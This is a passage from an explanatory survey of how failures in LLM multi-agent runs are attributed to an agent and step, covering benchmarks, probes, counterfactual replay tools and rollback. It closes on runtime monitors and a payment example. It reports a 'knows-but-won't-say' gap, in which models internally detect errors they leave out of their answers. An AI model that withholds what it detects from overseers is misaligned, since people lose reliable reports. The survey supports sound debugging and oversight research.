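Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0, and Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0 otherwise.

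A run can have several decisive errors. Here, either a correct report at step 5 or a proper check at step 6 would have led to the right answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest *t*.

LongRCA Bench defines the answer as the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error relevant to the failure and not repaired by the end. Here, that is step 5. Step 2 doesn't qualify because the Orchestrator repaired it, and step 6 doesn't qualify because a missed check lets an error through without introducing one. If the Orchestrator had asked for the wrong row and the Web Surfer had obeyed, the answer would be the step containing the Orchestrator's instruction.

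In TraceElephant, the step that caused a failure is the earliest one after which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. Chen and colleagues add that if a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that agent fails to catch it. The answer is therefore step 6, and the Checker is responsible. By the same reasoning, the verifier that approved the misread lodging price might be responsible instead of the lodging agent.

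A developer who follows LongRCA's answer would change how the Web Surfer reads tables, while one who follows TraceElephant's would change the Checker. Either change would have prevented the failure in this run, so neither answer is simply wrong.

### What the formulas allow

The definition of *τ*′ has a problem. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected one are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes step 2 decisive, although opening the 1978 table had nothing to do with the wrong answer. If we correct the year at step 2 and also make every later action correct, the Web Surfer reads the right row at step 5 and the run succeeds.

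The same argument applies to the first mistake in any failed run, as long as correct actions from that point on would solve the task. The rule picks the earliest decisive error, so it would always pick the first mistake of any kind. Most later mistakes would count as decisive too. The exceptions are those that come after damage no later action can undo, such as a deleted file.

On a narrower reading, only the one action changes, and the agents respond to it as they normally would. Correcting step 2 then leaves the misread row in place, so the first decisive error is at step 5. But on this reading, some failures have no decisive error. If the Web Surfer reads the wrong row and the Orchestrator then reports the player's walks instead of his at bats, correcting either mistake alone still gives a wrong answer. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so *τ*′ may succeed once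 and fail the next time. This is one reason to test explanations by replaying runs.

When several agents had made mistakes, the people who labelled Who&When chose the most severe mistake that led directly to the failure, rather than applying the formula exactly. Their labels are probably more sensible than the ones the formula would give, but they depend on judgement, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues admit that severity can be subjective.

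TraceElephant's formula errs in the opposite direction, by choosing too late a step. The Orchestrator could still have gone back to the table after step 6, so failure was not strictly inevitable until it answered at step 7. In any team whose orchestrator can recheck its evidence, the formula would place most failures at or near the final answer. The rule about roles prevents this, but someone then has to judge which agent was responsible for catching the mistake.

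### Reading the log whole, step by step or by halves

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 teams, on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. One team, Magentic-One, produced 58 of the failures. A program called CaptainAgent assembled the other 126 teams, each for one question, and their logs have at most ten steps.

Three experts labelled the failures. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, which comes to about 27 minutes per failure. Where an agent had searched the web, they visited the sites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels, and they discussed these until everyone agreed. They used Magentic-One's failures on only 30 randomly chosen GAIA questions because its long logs were so hard to label.

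Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the error:

- **Whole log:** the model receives the question and the complete log, and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model receives one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step is left.

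The table shows GPT-4o's results, averaged over tests in which the model was and was not given the correct answer to the question. The averages for all logs weight the short logs and Magentic-One's logs equally.

| Method | Right agent, all logs | Exact step, all logs | Exact step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 6.9% |
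| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | 4.2% |

The best results, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. The step result is less than three percentage points above a random guess. Reading the whole log helps the model identify the agent, probably because it can compare all the agents' behaviour. Reading step by step helps a little with finding the exact step, but the model has to decide before it knows whether the team later repaired the mistake.

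Combining the two methods worked better on Magentic-One's logs. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. It found the exact step in 12.3% of cases but used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log alone.

A developer may not need the exact step. Reading the whole log located the faulty step to within five steps in 43.1% of Magentic-One's failures. That precision could save a lot of reading in a 100-step log, but in a 15-step log the range covers most of the run.

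All three methods got worse as Magentic-One's logs got longer, and on logs with 93 to 130 steps they almost never identified the exact step that caused the failure. This result rests on few runs, because Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided 58 logs into five groups of about 12 each on average. A method that identified the right step 8% of the time would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing it in all 12 logs.

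The methods did better at identifying roughly which agent was most often at fault across many failures. All three picked the Web Surfer most often, as did the human annotators. This could help a developer decide which agent to improve first, although a program that always picked the Web Surfer would also get this right.

These results are from 2025, and newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on part of Who&When. On Magentic-One's logs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in 25.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 35.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3%. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 28 logs, which would mean Opus 4.8 found the exact step in only one more log than Opus 5. The labels have been public since 2025, so some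 of these models may have been trained on them.

### Separating inherited errors from new ones

LongRCA Bench, published in August 2026, was designed to test whether a method can find an error that many other steps follow. It contains 1,140 failures, with a median of 48 steps after the error. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested the three methods from Who&When and two newer ones, ECHO and FALAT. ECHO examines the log at several levels of detail and takes a vote among several analyses. FALAT traces which steps depended on which. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the five methods found the exact step in 2.8% to 13.2% of runs, and ECHO did best.

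Zhang, Feng and colleagues then introduced a method of their own, Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution, or RCTA. It needs no training, and works as follows:

1. A program cuts the log into segments of at most about 80 new steps.
2. A model summarises each segment and lists steps that might be relevant to the failure. Another call arranges the summaries into an outline of the run.
3. The program retrieves the original text of up to 80 listed steps. If a step belongs to a worker or a verifier, the program adds the most recent earlier handoff addressed to that agent.
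4. The model compares what each agent did with what it had been told to do, and decides whether the error was already in the instruction. It then names a responsible role and a step.
5. The program checks that the role and the step exist in the log, and asks the model once more if they do not.

On the baseball question, for example, RCTA would retrieve the Orchestrator's instruction along with the Web Surfer's report, so the model could check which of them first named a famous player instead of the right one.

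RCTA found the exact step that caused the failure in 24.1% of runs and the responsible role in 51.1%. The second figure is less impressive than it seems, because some roles cause far more failures than others. A program that always named the role most often at fault in each of the five sets of tasks would be right 40.3% of the time without reading any logs, though it would have the unfair advantage of using the labels to identify those roles.

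Most of RCTA's lead in naming the right role comes from the travel-planning runs, which make up 60% of the collection. RCTA named the right role in 41.2% of those runs, while the other methods scored between 2.8% and 7.4%. With about six roles to choose from, random guessing would do better than the other methods did, so something systematic must have caused their errors. On the remaining four sets combined, RCTA named the right role in about 66% of runs and ECHO in about 58%, while the program that always picks the most common role would reach about 63%.

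RCTA's lead on steps is more convincing, because it did best on all five sets of tasks. It also led with every model that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried on a smaller sample of 200 runs, 40 from each set. The table gives the share of steps identified exactly. The sample weights the sets equally, so its figures differ slightly from those for the full collection.

| Model | Whole log | Best method other than RCTA | RCTA |
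|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 20.5% | 31.5% |

The method of searching the log mattered more here than the choice among the four best models. RCTA running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat every other method running on GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3. Replacing V4-Flash with Kimi K3 improved RCTA by only nine runs out of 200. With the weakest model, however, RCTA had little advantage over the other methods.

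It is harder to say which part of RCTA is responsible. Zhang, Feng and colleagues removed its components one at a time, and accuracy fell each time, but no drop was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also did not give the methods equal budgets. RCTA's answers vary too. When they ran it three times on the same 30 failures, any two runs gave the same step only 50% to 57% of the time. A developer relying on its answer should at least run it more than once.

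### When annotators disagree

Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labeled the runs in LongRCA Bench, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. Some runs had two or three annotators. Before disagreements were resolved, pairs of annotators agreed on the role in 66.1% of cases and on the exact step in 40.3%.

When two annotators chose different steps, the steps were usually far apart. Only about one in six of these pairs were within five steps of each other, and 38.1% of all pairs were more than 20 steps apart. When two annotators blamed different roles, their chosen steps were a median of 42 steps apart. They evidently disagreed about what caused the failure rather than how to count the steps.

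A simple calculation shows what this could mean for the scores. Suppose every run has one true answer, each annotator finds it independently with probability *p*, and two annotators who are wrong never choose the same step. They would then agree with probability *p*². An agreement rate of 0.403 gives

*p* = √0.403 ≈ 0.63.

On these assumptions, even a perfect method would match a single annotator's label only 63% of the time. The final labels should be more accurate than a single annotator's, because two experts resolved the disagreements and the researchers re-examined every run. But 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round of labelling had only one annotation, so the researchers could not use disagreements to identify doubtful labels among them.

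The assumption that each failure has one true answer may also be wrong. In the invented run, one annotator could reasonably choose the misread row and another the careless check. Exact-step accuracy counts only the labelled step as correct, even if another is defensible. Zhang, Feng and colleagues mention another test, MP-Bench, that allows for several plausible steps. They removed 60 of 1,200 runs from their own collection because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence, but a developer can't discard a failure because it is puzzling.

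How often people agree with one another is a fairer human benchmark for RCTA. Zhang, Feng and colleagues took 294 runs with more than one annotation, repeatedly picked one human label per run at random, and scored the methods against those labels. RCTA matched the exact step in 23.5% of runs on average, while two people matched each other in 40.3% of pairs from the same runs. RCTA therefore agreed with a person a little more than half as often as a second person did, which leaves it well behind people, but by much less than its distance from 100% suggests.

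Methods can still be compared using noisy labels. RCTA had the highest exact-step accuracy in all 10,000 random selections of labels. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing methods than for estimating how often a method would send a developer to the wrong place.

For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. Before discussion, alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. These values cannot be compared directly with LongRCA's percentages. They are also hard to interpret because alpha requires several people to label the same trace independently, but the paper describes dividing the traces evenly among three annotators. It is unclear how many traces more than one person labeled independently.

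### Length and the other differences between collections

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the five older methods found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of Who&When's runs, compared with 2.8% to 13.2% of LongRCA's. RCTA's accuracy fell from 41.8% on Who&When to 24.1% on LongRCA. The median run has 10 steps in Who&When and 145 in LongRCA, but this difference in length may not explain the drop.

But the collections also differ in their tasks and in how they count steps. The agents ran on different models, in teams with different roles, and different people labelled the agents' mistakes under different rules. Zhang, Feng and colleagues warn that the gap does not isolate the effect of length.

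The gap is also partly due to LongRCA's longer runs, which have more steps to choose from. A random guess finds the right step about 14% of the time in Who&When and, judging from the average lengths, about 1% of the time in LongRCA. The best of the five older methods is about two and a half times as good as guessing on Who&When and about 13 times as good on LongRCA, so relative to guessing, the methods did better on the longer runs.

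The decline in accuracy with length among Magentic-One's own logs has fewer of these problems because the team stayed the same. But the tasks varied, and a team is likely to take more steps on a harder question, where the mistake may also be harder to recognise. To isolate length, researchers could add harmless steps to the log of one failed run, such as searches on an unrelated subject, without changing the error or its consequences. If accuracy fell by more than the larger number of steps to choose from would explain, length would be the cause.

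### Logs that include what each agent received

Most of Who&When's logs record the agents' outputs but not their full inputs. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

TraceElephant supplies the missing inputs. A small program between the agents and their language model passes on every request and saves it along with the reply. The collection has 220 failures from Magentic-One, Captain-Agent and from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Each trace also includes a description of the team, with its instructions, tools and code.

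Chen and colleagues tested an agent that could list all the outputs, open the input and output of any step, and then submit an answer. It ran on GPT-4o and had the correct answer or, for software, the test results. They then removed parts of the traces.

| Contents of the trace | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and team description | 66% | 30% |
| No team description | 57% | 23% |
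| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The 76% gain in step accuracy that the paper reports is relative. Accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, so the method still missed more than two thirds of the steps. Accuracy rose similarly when the model received everything at once, from 16% with outputs only to 28% with the full trace.

The fuller traces were longer, because the input to each call can repeat much of the earlier conversation, but accuracy still rose. This is good evidence that missing context can be a bigger obstacle than extra text. The comparison is cleaner than the one between Who&When and LongRCA because the failures and labels stayed the same. The result gives developers a strong reason to save what each agent received, even if nobody intends to read all of it.

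Early errors remained hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found the exact step for 8% of errors in the first third of the timeline, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or assignment often does no visible harm until a later step fails. Across the three systems, planners and orchestrators caused 18% to 29% of the failures. When the method could also restart the system from a suspected step, its step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

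### Following dependencies backwards

Another approach is to draw a graph in which each step points to the earlier steps it used. In the invented run, the final answer depends on the figure that the Checker approved. The Web Surfer reported that figure at step 5, based on the table it had opened at step 4. The 1978 table isn't on this path, so a method that works backwards from the answer can skip it. The method still has to distinguish the step that introduced the error from the steps that only passed it on.

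FALAT works this way, and its results in LongRCA Bench depended heavily on the model. On the sample of 200 runs, it found the exact step 2.5% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 14.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 18.0% with Kimi K3, possibly because weaker models make more wrong links, and a wrong link early in the search leads the method away from the error. RCTA did much better with Kimi K3, at 31.5%. RCTA's developers ran these tests and had an interest in the result.

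Several similar methods appeared in 2026. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists CHIEF, FALAT, adaptive influence graphs and DeFA as methods that use dependencies to guide their search, but includes none of them in its own comparison. The LongRCA test is therefore the clearest evidence of how one of these methods performs on long runs, and it gives little reason to prefer a graph to RCTA's simpler search for the preceding instruction.

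RecordRoute represents each log entry by its words and short strings of letters, and learns from labelled runs to rank the faulty entry above the others. It uses neither a dependency graph nor a language model. It found the exact step in 90.9% of cases on Who&When Pro, a collection of runs into which researchers inserted errors. On TraceElephant's natural failures, it found the exact step in 27.1% of cases, slightly more than the 23.9% for Qwen2.5-14B without training on the task.

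Inserted errors may leave telltale wording that natural ones do not. The runs with inserted errors are also shorter, with about six entries each compared with 27 in TraceElephant, so the way the errors arose may not explain the whole difference. RecordRoute performed poorly on agent frameworks that it had not seen in training. In tests by Duan and colleagues, it found 49.0% of the inserted errors in those frameworks, while always naming the last step would have found 49.4%.

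RecordRoute may be more useful for making a shortlist than for picking a single entry. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, its first choice was right in 37.5% of cases, and one of its first three choices was right in 77.8%. These logs average about nine entries, so a developer checking three choices would still have to read about a third of each log. A similar result on logs of 150 entries would save far more work, but Duan and colleagues did not test a set of logs with an average length that high.

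### Signals inside the judging model

When a model names the wrong step, it may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected something that did not affect its answer. Zheng and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

In one study, researchers gave each log to a small open model and saved its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, on logs with the faulty step labeled. They used the probe to score every step in new logs and predicted that the highest-scoring step was the faulty one.

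The probes found the exact step that caused the failure more often than any of three prompting methods, for all seven models and on both parts of Who&When. The table shows results for three of the models. In each cell, the first figure is for the short logs and the second is for the Magentic-One logs.

| Model | Best prompting method | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 23.8% / 10.7% | 36.5% / 25.0% | 38.1% / 28.6% |
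| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 14.3% / 7.1% | 47.6% / 28.6% | 30.2% / 10.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 22.2% / 7.1% | 46.0% / 28.6% | 34.9% / 25.0% |

Grafting is meant to put this information into the model's answer. Zheng and colleagues used the training logs to find attention heads, small components of the model, that concentrated on the faulty step. They also found heads that strongly influence which step number the model gives. On a new log, the program takes a vote among the first group to pick a step, then adds a signal to the second group that pushes the answer towards that step's number. The new log needs no label. Grafting did better than prompting in every case, though usually by less than the probe did.

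Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probes and prompting a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The grafting results give this interpretation some support, since the information came from the model's own attention. But the comparison is uneven, because only the probes learned from labelled failures. A probe may learn which kinds of entry usually contain the error, such as early reports from a browsing agent, and could then flag an entry even if the model detected nothing wrong with it.

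RecordRoute's results suggest that much of the probes' advantage over prompting could come from the training labels. RecordRoute used training labels but no language model, and it found the exact step that caused the failure in 37.5% of 126 short logs from Who&When. That is about the same as the weakest probes on the short logs and ten points below the strongest. The comparison is rough because the two studies split the data differently.

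The experiment also covers only models with at most 7 billion parameters. When Zheng and colleagues simply asked GPT-5.6 Terra, it found 52.4% of the steps in the short logs, more than any probe on the smaller models did. It is still unknown whether large models' activations are also more informative than their answers. A good test would train one classifier on a large model's activations and another on the words of the same logs, with the same labels. Only the first classifier's advantage over the second would be evidence that the model had detected something it left out of its answer.

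## Testing an explanation by changing a message and replaying the run

Someone who reads the log of a failed run can only propose an explanation for the failure. Suppose the Orchestrator gives the Web Surfer a vague instruction on the baseball question, and the Web Surfer reports the wrong player's figures. The vague instruction may have caused the mistake, but the Web Surfer might have misread the table after a precise instruction too. The reader can't tell which from the log, because it records only what happened after the vague instruction.

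A developer can test the explanation by restarting the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agents' state, taken just before the instruction. The developer makes the instruction precise and lets the agents continue. If they now answer 519, the explanation gains support. If the Web Surfer still reports the wrong row, the developer should look at how it reads tables. Restarting a run from a checkpoint with one message changed, to see whether the outcome changes, is called counterfactual replay.

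### How AGDebugger restarts a run

Epperson and colleagues built a tool called AGDebugger that lets a developer do this with a team of AutoGen agents. It works as follows:

1. Before the runtime processes each message, AGDebugger saves the state of every agent. For the Web Surfer, this includes the address of the open page and the scroll position. For the agent that runs code, there is little or nothing to save.
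2. The user reads the messages, chooses one and edits it.
3. AGDebugger loads the checkpoint from just before that message, so the Web Surfer, for example, returns to the page it had open then.
4. The conversation forks. Both branches share the messages before the edit, and AGDebugger adds new messages only to the new branch.
5. The edited message goes back into the queue, and the agents carry on from there.
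6. The user compares the branches, which appear side by side as columns with one small rectangle per message. On a test question, a tick or a cross marks whether each branch reached the right answer.

The user can also restart from a message without editing it, which shows what the team does on a second try.

With a single chatbot, a user can delete the end of the conversation and try again, because the model works only from the text. Agents also keep state outside the text. Suppose a developer deletes everything after message 30, when the Web Surfer had the batting table open, but the browser stays on the page it reached by message 71. The Orchestrator's next instruction is to sort the table, but the open page has no table. If the stall counter also keeps its later value, the team may abandon its plan after one more bad turn. The new run would then fail for reasons unrelated to the edit.

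### Fourteen people and two failed runs

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two failed runs, one on the baseball question and one on presidents' birthplaces. All 14 participants were research scientists or graduate students working at Microsoft, and all had experience with language models.

In part one, six people looked for errors and suggested fixes. Each examined one run with AGDebugger and the other with a reduced version that had no resets and no overview of the branches. They had 15 minutes per run and, with the full tool, read for about 10 minutes on average before trying an edit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages. It made explanations easier to try out, but participants described the errors equally well with both versions.

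Epperson and colleagues counted four main errors in the baseball run and described three of them. The Web Surfer found the right page but did not read the table correctly. The Orchestrator's instructions left out necessary steps, such as sorting the table. The agents often returned the famous player's figures.

In part two, eight new people received the list of errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They made 24 edits of three kinds. The examples all come from the baseball question, where the Orchestrator had told the Web Surfer to find the player with the most walks and give his number of at bats.

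| Kind of edit | Example | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding specific instructions | Sort the batting table by walks, highest first, and give the at bats in the top row. | 14 |
| Simplifying | Find the player with the most walks. (The user removed the request for his at bats.) | 5 |
| Changing the plan | The user added a hint to the original question that a Python library might have old baseball statistics. | 5 |

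Two of the eight people reached the right answer. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before returning results. Epperson and colleagues count the sorting edit as a simplification, but they use a very similar edit as their example of adding instructions, so the totals for each kind of edit are approximate.

Participants rated the ability to go back and edit messages 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, on average. Nobody changed the agents' standing instructions or models, apparently for fear of breaking something they didn't understand. Part two had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done worse with another tool. It also doesn't show whether the two successful edits would work again.

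### XAGen and complete reruns

A later tool, XAgen, is meant for both developers and people with less technical knowledge. For *XAgen*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 12 practitioners at their company. One said that checking a fix could take ten minutes because the whole workflow had to finish first. Another wanted to stop a run partway through and look at the inputs and outputs so far.

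XAGen turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language model judges whether each task's output meets the task's goal and explains why. The flowchart also shows how often each task has succeeded. The user can comment on an output, edit an agent's instructions and run the workflow again.

Eight people used XAGen to improve two workflows, one that designed a web page and one that wrote part of an academic paper. They also worked with raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool, and rated XAGen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked its flowchart best. Some copied the judging model's reasons straight into the agents' instructions. Wang and colleagues did not measure how quickly people found errors or whether their corrections were right, but they plan to in later work. As with AGDebugger, the evidence that XAGen helps comes mostly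 from the opinions of a few people at one company.

XAGen's replay function only plays back stored events, so to test a change, the user has to run the whole workflow again. The agents then make all their earlier choices again too, so a better result may come from a lucky search near the start rather than from the change.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much difference this makes. They collected 536 failed runs on web tasks, including 181 by Magentic-One. When they ran a task again without a recording, the original failure recurred 68.0% of the time. Their tool, SymTrace, also starts the team from the beginning, but it answers each request to a model or tool with the recorded reply, after checking that the request matches the record. At a chosen point it stops using the recording, and the agents continue live. With SymTrace the failure recurred 80.8%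 of the time, but only 52.4% of failures recurred in all three replays, even though the replays began identically.

Luan and colleagues also compared ways to repair failed runs. Three methods restarted the whole task, two of them with feedback on the failed answer, and none fixed more than 6.9% of failures in up to three attempts. A single targeted correction at a suspicious step fixed 20.2%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain that difference, though the targeted correction still left about four out of five failures unfixed.

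### Allowing for luck

An edited run may succeed even if the edit had no effect. Let *q* be the chance that the run succeeds when replayed from the same checkpoint without the edit. If the edit has no effect, the chance that *n* edited replays all succeed is *qⁿ*.

Suppose *q* is 20%. One success after an edit then proves little, since it would happen by luck one time in five. Three successes out of three would happen by luck with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%.

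This calculation assumes that the replays are independent and that each has the same chance of success. The assumption fails if something outside the run affects all of them. For example, an advertisement might usually cover the table on a baseball website but be missing one afternoon. Three replays that afternoon could all succeed even if the edit made no difference. A developer can guard against this by alternating edited and unedited replays.

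Trying many edits also makes a lucky success more likely. If someone makes five useless edits and runs each one once, with a 20% chance of success per run, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Several participants in the AGDebugger study made five edits, so a single success at the end of a session is weak evidence about its cause. Running the successful edit three more times would be a much better test.

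In practice *q* is unknown, and a few replays give only a rough estimate. If five unedited replays all fail, *q* could still be as high as about 45% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, three edited replays would all succeed 9% of the time even if the edit made no difference. It is better to compare edited and unedited replays directly. If five edited replays all succeed and five unedited ones all fail, there are five successes among ten replays. If the edit made no difference, the chance that all five would be in the edited group is 1 in 252, or 0.4%.

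Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this comparison into a test of how well models diagnose failures. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is

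(successes with the new action)/5 − (successes with the original action)/5.

In the tasks, a single agent issues refunds, cancels orders and corrects stock records in the simulated back office of an online shop. Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. They kept a failed run only if replaying the agent's own action at a chosen step led to success at most one time in five. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

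A high score means a model can find a place where changing one action would have made the run succeed, which may not be where the run first went wrong. In the invented baseball run, correcting either the Web Surfer or the Checker would have led to success, so replay can't settle which one to blame.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for luck in another way, by having the agent redo one step several times under its usual settings and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This can show whether the outcome depended on a chance choice at that step. It is less useful for a mistake that the agent makes every time, because all the new attempts will contain it. So far, the method has been validated only on artificial examples in which the true cause is known.

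### AgenTracer's automated search

A program can also look for the decisive error by trying corrections one after another. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to label failed runs without human annotators. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting at the first step, it proposes a small correction that should not give away the whole solution. The program replays the run with that correction. If the run still fails, the program restores the original action and moves to the next step. It labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the decisive error.

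The program also makes new failures out of successful runs. It picks steps at random, corrupts one action and replays the run. If the run now fails, the program labels the corrupted step as the cause.

These methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six agent systems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used them to train AgenTracer-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads a log and identifies the faulty agent and step. On Magentic-One's 58 failures in Who&When, AgenTracer-8B found the exact step in 20.7% of cases when it wasn't given the correct answer to the question, compared with 3.5% for the same model before training and 19.0% for the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. That is about ten more steps than the untrained model found, but only one more than Claude. On the short logs, Claude was slightly ahead, at 38.8% against 37.3%.

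The training clearly taught the model something useful, but some of the labels may be wrong. The published algorithm replays the run only once for each correction and never replays the unedited run for comparison. Suppose the real error is at step 30, earlier corrections have no effect, and each replay has an independent 5% chance of succeeding by luck. The program must test 29 earlier steps before it reaches the error, and the chance that at least one of those replays succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or about 77%. If one does, the program stops early and blames a harmless step. Longer runs create more chances for this mistake, so repeating each replay is especially important for them.

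A correction can also give away the answer, because the model that writes it has access to that answer. If a correction to the Orchestrator's plan names the right baseball player, the run could succeed regardless of what went wrong earlier. Canale and Soulis reduce this risk by discarding free-text explanations from the replacement action, so that these can't give the agent hints.

*DoVer* (2025) tests fewer steps because it first generates a hypothesis about where the run failed, then edits the run at that point and replays it. It compares a progress score as well as the final result, which helps when an edit fixes one error but the team later fails because of another.

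### Imperfect checkpoints and ignored edits

A replay is a fair test only if the restored run matches the original up to the edit. AGDebugger restores the run approximately, reopening the Web Surfer's page at the right scroll position and relying on the agents to work out where they are. This is often enough, but it can fail if, for example, the Web Surfer had sorted the batting table with a click. The reopened page may show the table in its original order. If it does, and the user edits the next message to ask for the top row, the Web Surfer will report the wrong player and a good edit will appear not to have helped.

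Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by using a simulated environment that always responds to the same actions in the same way. Before testing a correction, their program repeats every earlier action and checks that each result matches the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who claims to have found a cause by replay should report a measurement of how well the replay restored the state. They name several methods that don't report one, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay.

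Real websites also change between the original run and the replay. SymTrace avoids this problem up to the edit by using recorded replies. After the edit, the agents may open pages that nobody recorded, and the program has to fetch the current versions. If the statistics site has changed its layout since the first run, the agents in the edited branch face a different task from the original. Replaying the unedited run on the same day as the edited one would help to show whether changes to the site caused a difference in the results.

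Edits near the end of a conversation often have little effect, because the model's context still contains all the earlier messages. If ten messages name the famous player, correcting the eleventh may not be enough. Participants in the AGDebugger study were often unsure whether an edit had worked, and the two who reached the right answer had both edited early messages. But after an early edit the agents redo more of the run, so they have more chances to avoid a later mistake by luck. A late message may therefore be the source of the error even if editing it doesn't fix the run, and a successful early edit doesn't prove that the original error was early.

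### Actions that cannot be undone

A checkpoint can return an agent to the moment before it sent an email, but the email stays sent. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, compare this problem with transactions in a database, where a program can cancel a group of changes together if one of them fails. They divide the state of a team into three parts:

| State | Can a program undo changes to it? | Can a program recreate it after a failure? |
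|---|---|---|
| An agent's context and private files | Yes, with a saved copy or an isolated workspace | Files it has produced, but not the context |
| The orchestrator's plan and task records | Yes | Yes, from a log |
| Outside systems, such as databases and web services | Only if the change has not yet taken effect; otherwise it needs a compensating action | Only if repeating the operation is harmless |

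To recreate a context, a program has to save the text, as AGDebugger does, because the model may write something different if asked again. A compensating action makes up for a change without erasing it. For example, a shop can refund a mistaken charge, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. Some operations are safe to repeat, such as setting a price to $10, but repeating a $10 charge takes the customer's money twice.

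Undoing a whole task is harder than undoing one change. Suppose a worker edits a file, adds a record to a database and orders a part from a supplier. If the program restores only the file, the record and the order remain even though the edit is gone. If another worker has since changed the same database, restoring an old copy would erase that worker's change too.

Mraz and colleagues propose giving every action in a task the same identifier, so that a program can find and reverse all of them. The program would also log every model output and tool reply and reuse them in a replay. Outside services would ignore repeated requests and treat changes as provisional until the orchestrator confirmed them. This is mostly a plan for future systems. Their experiments tested how coding agents interfere with one another when they work in parallel, but did not test the rollback. The rollback would also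 require many outside services to change how they operate.

Until then, replaying a run that affects the outside world can repeat those effects, and ruling out luck takes several replays. Ten replays from a checkpoint just before an email is sent would send ten emails. A developer can replace the email tool with an imitation that stores messages without sending them, but if the next step depends on the recipient's answer, the developer has to make one up. Epperson and colleagues recommend that developers put safeguards before actions that cannot be undone, such as a check on each action before the agent carries it out.

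## Watching a run while it is under way

Unlike a developer debugging a finished run, a monitor has to judge each message as it arrives, usually without a correct answer to compare it with. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the job as deciding after every step whether to let the run continue or to raise an alarm and name the agent and step at fault. To prevent harm, the monitor has to decide before the harmful action takes place.

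Finding an error is hard even when the run is over and known to have failed. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 the complete logs of 126 short failed runs. In repeated tests, the models named the exact step where the error occurred in 45% to 50% of them. A monitor watching a run under way has less evidence and must also work out whether anything is wrong.

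### A payment that looks correct

Suppose an orchestrator at a small company has to pay a supplier's invoice. This run is invented.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | A records worker looks up the supplier's account number. |
| 15 | The records worker enters a new account number, which the company's accountant has confirmed. |
| 21 | The orchestrator tells a payment worker to send $4,000 to the account number from step 12. |

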